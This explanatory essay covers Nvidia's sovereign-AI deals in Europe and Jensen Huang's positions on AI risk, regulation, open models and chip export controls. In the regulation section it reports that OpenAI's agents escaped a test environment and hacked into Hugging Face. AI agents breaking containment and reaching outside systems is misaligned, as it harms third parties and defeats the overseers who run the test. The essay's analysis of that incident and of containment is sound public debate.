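On 11 June 2025, at the VivaTech trade fair in Paris, NVIDIA (2025) announced several more projects. The French AI developer Mistral would build a cloud platform with 18,000 Grace Blackwell systems in its first phase. Nvidia and its partners would build an "industrial AI cloud" in Germany with 10,000 Blackwell GPUs, which manufacturers would use for design, simulation and robotics. By comparison, the Scaleway supercomputer that Lee described as Europe's most powerful of its kind in early 2024 had 1,016 GPUs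 of an older generation.

France has the clearest evidence of delivery, although it comes from Nvidia, the seller. A year after the announcement, Nvidia wrote that Mistral's 18,000 systems were operational. Mistral was also building a 44-megawatt data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel and aimed to have 200 megawatts across Europe by 2027. The largest French project, a campus that Mistral is developing with Nvidia, the state investment bank Bpifrance and the investment company MGX, was still only planned. It would have a 1.4-gigawatt facility, with more than 30 times the capacity of the one at Bruyères-le-Châtel.

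Mistral trained its Mistral Large 4 model on 4,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs in European data centres and was due to publish the weights on 27 October 2026, according to Dina (2026) in *Nvidia plans $2B in European AI deals in the next week*.

Nvidia's totals for Europe are much less useful for tracking delivery. In June 2025 it announced that its European projects would provide more than 3,000 exaflops of computing power (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second). A year later, NVIDIA (2026) reported 800 exaflops "deployed or announced since last year". The lower figure doesn't mean that Europe's plans shrank, because the two announcements cover different sets of projects and may count calculations differently. The 2026 release, for example, lists one Italian machine, IT4LIA, at 82 exaflops for training and 164 for running models. The 800 exaflops also include computers that nobody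 has built yet, so the total doesn't show how much computing power Europe actually has.

### The October 2026 tour

On 13 October 2026, Huang began a tour of Europe in Paris, where President Macron welcomed him. He announced that Nvidia would invest $2 billion in Europe within a week, on top of $8 billion over the previous year. He also named four French start-ups that would get money. Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia plans $2 billion in new European AI investments* describes their businesses as digital health care (Doctolib), robotics (Genesis AI), business planning software (Pigment) and new materials (Entalpic).

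The four companies use AI but do not build national computing infrastructure. By investing in them, Nvidia helps create local demand for the data centres it wants countries to build.

In London, Huang announced stakes in five start-ups on stage in a converted church. He shouted "I am giving you money!" three times, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang targets Europe with multibillion-dollar AI plan* (Basu, 2026).

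In Stockholm he helped launch Sferical One, a supercomputer built on Nvidia systems. Its consortium is led by the drug company AstraZeneca, the telecoms company Ericsson, the defence company Saab, the bank SEB and Wallenberg Investments. DIGITIMES's *NVIDIA CEO and Sweden's Technology Leaders Discuss Compute's Next Chapter* (2026), which reads like Nvidia's own publicity, says Sferical One will let Nordic researchers customise and run Nemotron models. Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, spoke at the event, but the supercomputer is a Swedish industry project.

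The German government was more directly involved. On 19 October, at an investment summit in Berlin, the economy ministry signed a memorandum of understanding with Nvidia but gave no details, according to *Germany signs AI partnership with Nvidia at Berlin investment summit* (Stanciuc, 2026). ntv's *Bund kooperiert mit Nvidia bei Entwicklung von KI-Robotik* (2026) reported that two ministries had signed, and called the document a declaration of intent. The aim is to develop "physical AI", AI that controls robots, machines and cars. The government expected about a dozen companies to take part, including Siemens, Audi and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs, according to *Federal Government announces AI partnership with Nvidia* (2026). Nvidia also named four German start-ups it intended to invest in.

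Chancellor Friedrich Merz told German companies, "Please open your doors for AI to make use of your data." Huang used part of his time with Merz to argue against regulating too early.

Two days later, Huang gave the keynote at Nvidia's conference in Berlin. He presented a ready-made computing centre in a box like a shipping container, which he said would cut data-centre setup time from months to days. Nvidia also offered a "sovereign" package of its chips and a new family of open-weight models, according to Basu. A government that bought it would get its hardware and its starting model from the same American company.

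trend's *Nvidia investiert 10 Milliarden in Europa* (2026) reports that Huang told the audience Nvidia had invested nearly $10 billion in the past year and had announced stakes in 14 start-ups in the last week. The $10 billion seems to be the $8 billion he had mentioned in Paris plus the $2 billion of new deals. If so, it includes investments that Nvidia had announced only days earlier and may not have paid for yet. The money also buys shares in companies, so it can't be added to what European operators spend on Nvidia's chips.

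### Why would a government want this?

Language is the most concrete reason. Developers in the United States and China have little commercial reason to make their models good at every regional language, and a local team with local data can do better. Besides Sarvam in India, Nvidia points to Luciole, a family of French-focused models that the company LINAGORA trained on a French public supercomputer using Nvidia's tools. Luciole's largest model has 23 billion parameters, so a country doesn't need a gigawatt data center campus to get a model in its own language.

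A second reason is control of data. A hospital or ministry may be unable or unwilling to send its records to a foreign company, and a data centre at home makes it easier to keep them under local law. NVIDIA gives the example of France's economy and finance ministry, where AI agents reportedly cut document searches from two days to two minutes and saved €2 million for 10,000 employees, or €200 per employee. If those figures are right, the software is useful, but the ministry might have saved just as much with a foreign cloud.

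Governments also want bargaining power. ABC News' *Nvidia CEO encourages Europe's lagging AI sector* (2026) puts Europe's share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 5%, compared with 75% for the United States. A country that rents all its computing from American cloud companies has little leverage if those companies raise prices or Washington tells them to cut off service. DFRLab's *The sovereignty trap* (2024) is mostly critical of sovereign AI, but accepts that the United States disrupting or shutting down vital digital infrastructure is a real concern.

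DFRLab mainly worries about how governments will use the control they gain. It argues that national AI systems could weaken international cooperation, leave the state as the only judge of people's rights, and help authoritarian governments push their own version of events. Open models don't solve this, because a government that can adapt a model to its national languages can also train it to avoid criticising the government. Nvidia recommends "responsible, trustworthy AI aligned to local policies", which in some countries include censorship.

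### Does it replace one dependence with another?

Basu concludes that countries trying to secure their independence may end up relying more than ever on one American company. In June 2026, Nvidia's own publicity put its share of Europe's AI factory buildout at over 90%, which supports Basu's conclusion. The US government can also decide who gets the chips, as it did with Humain and G42.

Huang's answer is open models. In Paris he argued that they cost less to run and that countries can customise them for their own languages and sovereignty. Dina replies that open weights make the model cheaper but "leave the hardware bill exactly where it was", with Nvidia. Six days before Huang made his argument in Paris, the chairman of the Chinese company Alibaba told an audience in Turin that open source was the only way for Europe to be truly independent. Alibaba also sells the computing power that open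 models need.

Dina is right about the bill, but owning chips is still safer than renting them from a foreign cloud company. A cloud provider can end its service at short notice, whereas a country with its own data centre can keep running its existing chips and models if Nvidia stops selling to it or the US government blocks sales. This protection is temporary, because the chips will fall behind and eventually fail, and the government will have to buy from Nvidia again in a few years. A government that mainly fears a sudden cut-off may still find it worth paying for.

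### Is Nvidia paying its own customers?

The other objection is that Nvidia invests in its own customers. Nvidia buys shares in a company, the company buys Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia reports the sale as revenue. This makes demand look stronger than it would be if customers had to find all their money elsewhere. If the customer fails, Nvidia also loses both its investment and future orders.

Nvidia's holdings in companies that buy its chips reached $99 billion by July 2026, up from about $7 billion a year earlier, according to Dina. Basu reports that investors were scrutinising these circular flows in October 2026, after a plunge in the shares and bonds of CoreWeave, an Nvidia-backed cloud company that borrows to buy Nvidia's chips.

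Nvidia's European stakes are a fairly weak example of the problem. They come to about a tenth of that $99 billion, and companies like Doctolib and Pigment probably spend much more on staff than on chips. Huang has responded to talk of a bubble by insisting that demand is still accelerating, though he would have an obvious reason to say so even if it weren't.

Sovereign AI could make Nvidia's finances less circular, because governments and established industrial companies have money that didn't come from Nvidia. This is clearest with buyers like AstraZeneca and Ericsson, and less clear with the planned 1.4-gigawatt campus in France, where Nvidia is a partner in a project that would presumably buy huge numbers of its chips. Bpifrance, France's public investment bank, is also a partner, so French taxpayers could share the losses if the campus couldn't find enough paying users.

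## What does Huang say about AI risk and regulation?

Huang also uses his visits to tell governments how to regulate AI. In Berlin in October 2026 he told Chancellor Merz, "There's nothing to regulate if the industry doesn't thrive." Nvidia has an obvious interest in light regulation because it sells more chips when AI labs build faster, and it would like to sell more of them in China. It also owns Hugging Face, a popular platform for hosting AI models, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut* (2026). Huang's arguments may still be right, but these interests are a good reason to check them carefully.

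Nvidia was more open to regulation in 2023. It signed the White House pledge to let independent experts test its models, and its chief scientist, Bill Dally, told senators that checking exceptionally large new models was a natural job for regulators. By September 2026, Huang was saying that AI needed no new laws. He still wants thorough testing and supports outside auditors, so the main change is on whether the government should require either.

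### How dangerous is AI, and do warnings do harm?

In July 2026 Huang told Axios (2026) that the idea of AI ending humanity was "complete nonsense". He said the same of the forecast that AI would destroy half of American jobs. He said the greater danger was scaring workers and companies away from using AI.

That September, CBS News asked Huang whether AI would end the world by 2030, and he put the chance at 0% (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). Days later, the New York Times podcaster Ezra Klein asked him about Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who puts the chance of societal destruction at 10%. Huang called it "irresponsible" to say such things and said the estimate had no basis in science (Dina, 2026, *'Don't ship the product'*). He pointed out that Hinton had once advised people to stop training radiologists.

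Huang's radiology example is fair. He had explained it more fully in April in *Jensen Huang*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that reading a scan is a task, but a radiologist's job is to care for patients, and that there is now a shortage of radiologists. The example shows that Hinton can be badly wrong about jobs, but it provides very little evidence about whether people can keep control of systems much more capable than today's.

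Huang's figure has the same weakness as Hinton's, because neither comes from a measurement. Dina objects that the AI labs never say the risk is zero, and that they publish thresholds and risk estimates because they are uncertain. Huang's and Hinton's figures may not conflict, since Huang was talking about 2030, whereas Hinton's 10%, as reported, has no deadline.

Dina also accuses Huang of changing his mind, because he first said that companies should pause or pace themselves if they felt out of control, and later told CBS that the industry should go as fast as it can. The change looks smaller than that, because Huang has given both pieces of advice in a single answer. *Нам не потрібне регулювання ШІ — каже Дженсен Хуанг з Nvidia* (Сизов, 2026) reports that at Dreamforce, a Salesforce conference, he told companies to move as fast as possible, and to pause if a product was going to be unsafe.

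Huang was already complaining that warnings about AI do harm around the start of 2026, when he said on the *No Priors* podcast that the "doomer narrative" was "not helpful to society", as TechSpot reported. In an interview covered by Fortune (2026), he said that if warnings convinced graduates not to become software engineers, and the United States then needed more of them, the warnings would have hurt the country. In June he told the Associated Press that people's lives would improve if society embraced AI more fully (*Society needs ‘new social norms’ in the age of AI*, 2026).

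The best-known target of this complaint is Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who had warned of heavy white-collar job losses. Huang replied in Axios' *Behind the Curtain — Jensen vs. Dario* (2025) that AI would create far more jobs, and better ones. Both men expected AI smarter than humans to arrive soon and radically change how people work, but they disagreed about what would happen to the workers.

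Huang is right that a false warning can do harm. A student who gives up on a career because of a bad forecast may lose years. But if Amodei is even partly right, workers and governments will need time to prepare, and reassurance would take that time away. The harm a warning does depends mostly on whether it is true, and Huang can't settle that by describing the harm false warnings do.

Huang has also questioned the motives of people who warn about AI risks. At a Goldman Sachs conference on 10 September 2026, he said people were talking so much about cybersecurity because the industry was "getting ready to launch some products", according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). Some of the talk probably is marketing, but OpenAI's agents had in fact broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face. When Klein raised the incident two weeks after the conference, Huang treated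 it as a serious engineering failure.

### Should governments regulate AI or the products built with it?

Huang wants governments to regulate products. At King Charles's AI meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland on 17 September 2026, he told journalists that social media is a product but AI is a technology that goes into many products (Stanciuc, 2026, *Regulate the products*). Health care and transport already have their own rules. He said authorities should watch for cases where AI "goes wrong" and add new laws when needed.

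This was slightly more open to legislation than his remarks at Dreamforce a few days earlier. There he called safety an engineering problem rather than a legal one, and argued that market forces would keep companies from releasing dangerous products. Ingham (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI needs no new laws or regulations*, contrasts this with Anthropic's call for the labs to set joint safety standards. Either version of Huang's view leaves little room for rules about the models themselves, like those in California and the EU.

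There is a decent case for regulating products, because the same model can write advertisements or advise a surgeon, and an aviation or medical regulator will know much more about the dangers in its field than a general AI regulator. Nvidia's own risk levels depend partly on where customers will use a model.

At Dumfries House, Huang blamed AI's security problems on products that weren't ready for release. He likewise told Klein, "If your product is not ready to ship, don't ship the product." But a model can do damage before it becomes part of any product. Delaying a release wouldn't have protected Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents escaped during a test.

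Huang answered Klein on testing by saying that the incident showed two engineering problems, containment and alignment. Containment means isolating agents so that they can't reach outside systems. Huang described alignment as telling software which ways of reaching its goal are off limits. He added that if the labs say they have no way to contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down".

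This remedy is more drastic than most of the regulation he opposes, and it's unclear who would carry it out. Huang said that companies are free to hold back unsafe products, and that they face civil and perhaps criminal liability if they don't. "I'm saying that we have lots of laws and regulations. Apply it," he said, according to TechSpot. But liability mostly comes after the damage, and a company might not be able to pay for a disaster on the scale he described. A government would also struggle to know which labs to shut unless it could inspect their containment before an accident.

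Klein's strongest objection was about competition. More than 1,300 employees of AI labs had said in a signed letter that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down on its own. Huang rejected this, saying that nobody is forcing the labs to release untested products and that they are "companies with agency". That's true, but the employees were worried about what happens to a careful company when its rivals keep going. Huang's answer doesn't deal with that, and his advice to go as fast as possible adds to the pressure.

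Huang has better grounds for distrusting the labs' proposals to slow down together. He told Klein it was new to him for chief executives to want exemptions from antitrust and product liability rules so they could slow down. According to TechSpot, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI already face an antitrust lawsuit over an agreement to slow AI development, which the plaintiffs call self-serving. In July, Huang had also said that some companies hoped for regulations "to their advantage". He didn't name any, but Axios noted that critics say the same of Anthropic and OpenAI.

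A law that applied to every lab would solve the antitrust problem, since the companies would no longer be making a private deal. It could still favour the biggest labs if it were expensive to follow, which is a reason to write it carefully, perhaps with exemptions for the smaller developers Dally worried about in 2023.

Huang also asked Washington not to base AI restrictions on scenarios that haven't happened. Waiting is sensible for ordinary faults, because regulators can learn from the first few accidents, but it works badly for a catastrophe, where the first accident may be the one the law was supposed to prevent.

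Huang supports outside safety auditors, which is the most promising part of his position. At the All-In Summit in September, he compared them to financial auditors, according to 虎嗅网's *黄仁勋最新Allin现场对话录，揭秘 AI 时代的权力图谱与生存法则* (2026). He told Klein that Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into verification and 20% into design, while most labs put 80% into capabilities. He expects the labs to reverse that balance and thinks the computing power they use for evaluation could grow tenfold.

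Huang doesn't seem to have said whether these audits should be compulsory. Financial audits are useful largely because listed companies can't skip them or hide a bad result. Nvidia hasn't set much of an example, since its own safety framework doesn't require outside approval for models at any risk level.

### Do open models make AI safer?

Huang defended open models at a Washington conference on 2 December 2026 (Dille, *Jensen Huang calls for stronger government partnership in surprise conference appearance*, 2026). He wasn't on the programme but joined a panel on safety and security (Euronews, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang makes surprise appearance at Washington conference*, 2026). The next day, he told the Senate in written testimony that open models help researchers examine AI and improve its safety and security.

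Huang had given Patel a longer version in April. He expects thousands of other agents to surround each powerful AI agent and keep it safe and secure. Many start-ups are trying to build those guards, and they need open models to do it. He added that a lot of open-source work comes from China and that the United States shouldn't suffocate it.

At the All-In Summit, Huang made an economic argument for open models instead. He said that 80% of AI start-ups used open models during a six-month period in which venture capitalists invested $400 billion, and he compared closed models to bottled water and open ones to free water. This is a good argument about cost and access, but it isn't evidence about safety.

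The main objection to publishing a model's weights is that attackers get the model too, and can remove its safeguards. Patel gave the example of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic said had found thousands of serious flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic kept the model from the public so that companies could patch their software first. Publishing the weights would have removed that head start, because attackers could have started looking for the same flaws on the same day as the defenders.

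Huang is right that outside researchers can study a model far more closely when they have its weights. That is a strong reason to release the weights of models whose abilities are already common, but a much weaker one for the first model with a dangerous new ability, since that is when defenders most need a head start. His rule about not shipping unsafe products should be strictest for open models, because the developer can't withdraw them after release.

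By July 2026 the US government was considering whether to restrict powerful Chinese open models over alleged theft and security risks, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026). The White House's top science official accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of building its Kimi model by distilling an Anthropic model, which means training on that model's outputs. The official also said Moonshot had probably used Nvidia chips.

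### Do export controls protect the United States?

Huang thinks strict controls on selling chips to China do more harm than good. He argued this at length in his April interview with Patel, who said he wasn't sure of the answer and was playing devil's advocate.

Huang first argued that China already has enough computing power to build dangerous models. He said it makes 60% of the world's mainstream chips, has plentiful energy, and employs half of the world's AI researchers. Its chipmakers are limited to an older manufacturing process, but he said they can make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. He also said Anthropic trained Mythos on a "fairly mundane" amount of computing power, which China has in abundance.

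Huang also argued that if Chinese developers can't buy from Nvidia, they will design their models for chips from Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese competitor. Because those models are often open, he said, they will spread to other countries, which will eventually want Huawei's chips too. He said the controls had already made Nvidia lose most of its share of the Chinese market and had sped up the growth of China's chip industry.

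Patel replied that the amount of computing power matters, even if China has some. He cited estimates that China could produce about a tenth as much as the United States. With less computing power, Chinese labs reach each new capability later, which gives American companies time to fix their software. The Chinese labs can also run fewer copies of a model, and a million AI hackers are much more dangerous than a thousand. Chinese AI companies themselves say that a shortage of computing power is holding them back.

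Patel also doubted that selling chips would keep China dependent on Nvidia. Apple and Tesla sold excellent products there, and Chinese companies still learned to compete with them. Anthropic runs its models on three kinds of chip. Huang answered that switching takes a lot of work and that chips are much harder to replace than cars. This is probably true for a small company or a government that wants a ready-made system, but less so for a large lab.

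Patel then asked how Nvidia's chips could be so much better than Huawei's if China would do the same thing without them. Huang said that people take the only option they have when there isn't a better one. That explains why Huawei is growing, but it also means that Chinese labs are using worse chips, which is the purpose of the export controls. He then said, "of course we're going to send them compute. So what?"

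Huang's statement that the United States has 100 times more computing power than anywhere else also weakens his own argument. If that's even roughly right, a modest number of Nvidia chips would make a big difference to China.

The most hostile comparison came from Amodei, who, as Patel recalled it, likened the argument for chip sales to boasting about selling nuclear weapons to North Korea because Boeing made the missile casings. Huang called this "lunacy". He said that China can make chips itself, and that by the same logic the United States could refuse to sell it memory chips or even electricity. He would rather have American and Chinese researchers agree on what not to use AI for. The comparison is certainly unfair, since chips have so many harmless uses. But Huang agreed that it would be bad if a Chinese lab got to the next Mythos first, and talks between researchers would take time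 to prevent anything.

Patel is more convincing about the next few years, but Huang may be right about the decade after that. A government that expects AI to become dangerous soon should care more about slowing China now than about who sells it chips in 2035. Huang thinks the danger is exaggerated, which helps explain why he weighs the two differently.

On 3 December 2026, Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee. He said he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). NPR reported that he had not previously acknowledged the smuggling (*What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip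 smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, called the smuggling a "huge national security scandal".

In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) wrote that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer "it believed was diverting" them to China. This denial is narrow, because a company that hadn't looked very hard for diversion could truthfully say the same. He also listed new precautions, including a chief compliance officer, a board committee on export controls, and technology called Fleet Intelligence that helps detect smuggling. He wrote that no company could stop smuggling alone.

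The smuggling weakens Huang's claim that China has all the chips it needs, since buyers would have little reason to take the risk if Huawei's chips were as good and as easy to get. It also means the controls keep fewer chips out of China than their supporters hoped. Huang told the senators that compliance was "essential to protecting national security" and that Nvidia would follow whatever policy the government chose. But he still wanted the world's AI to run on American technology, with the United States getting the best chips first and in the largest numbers, which would leave room to sell some to China.
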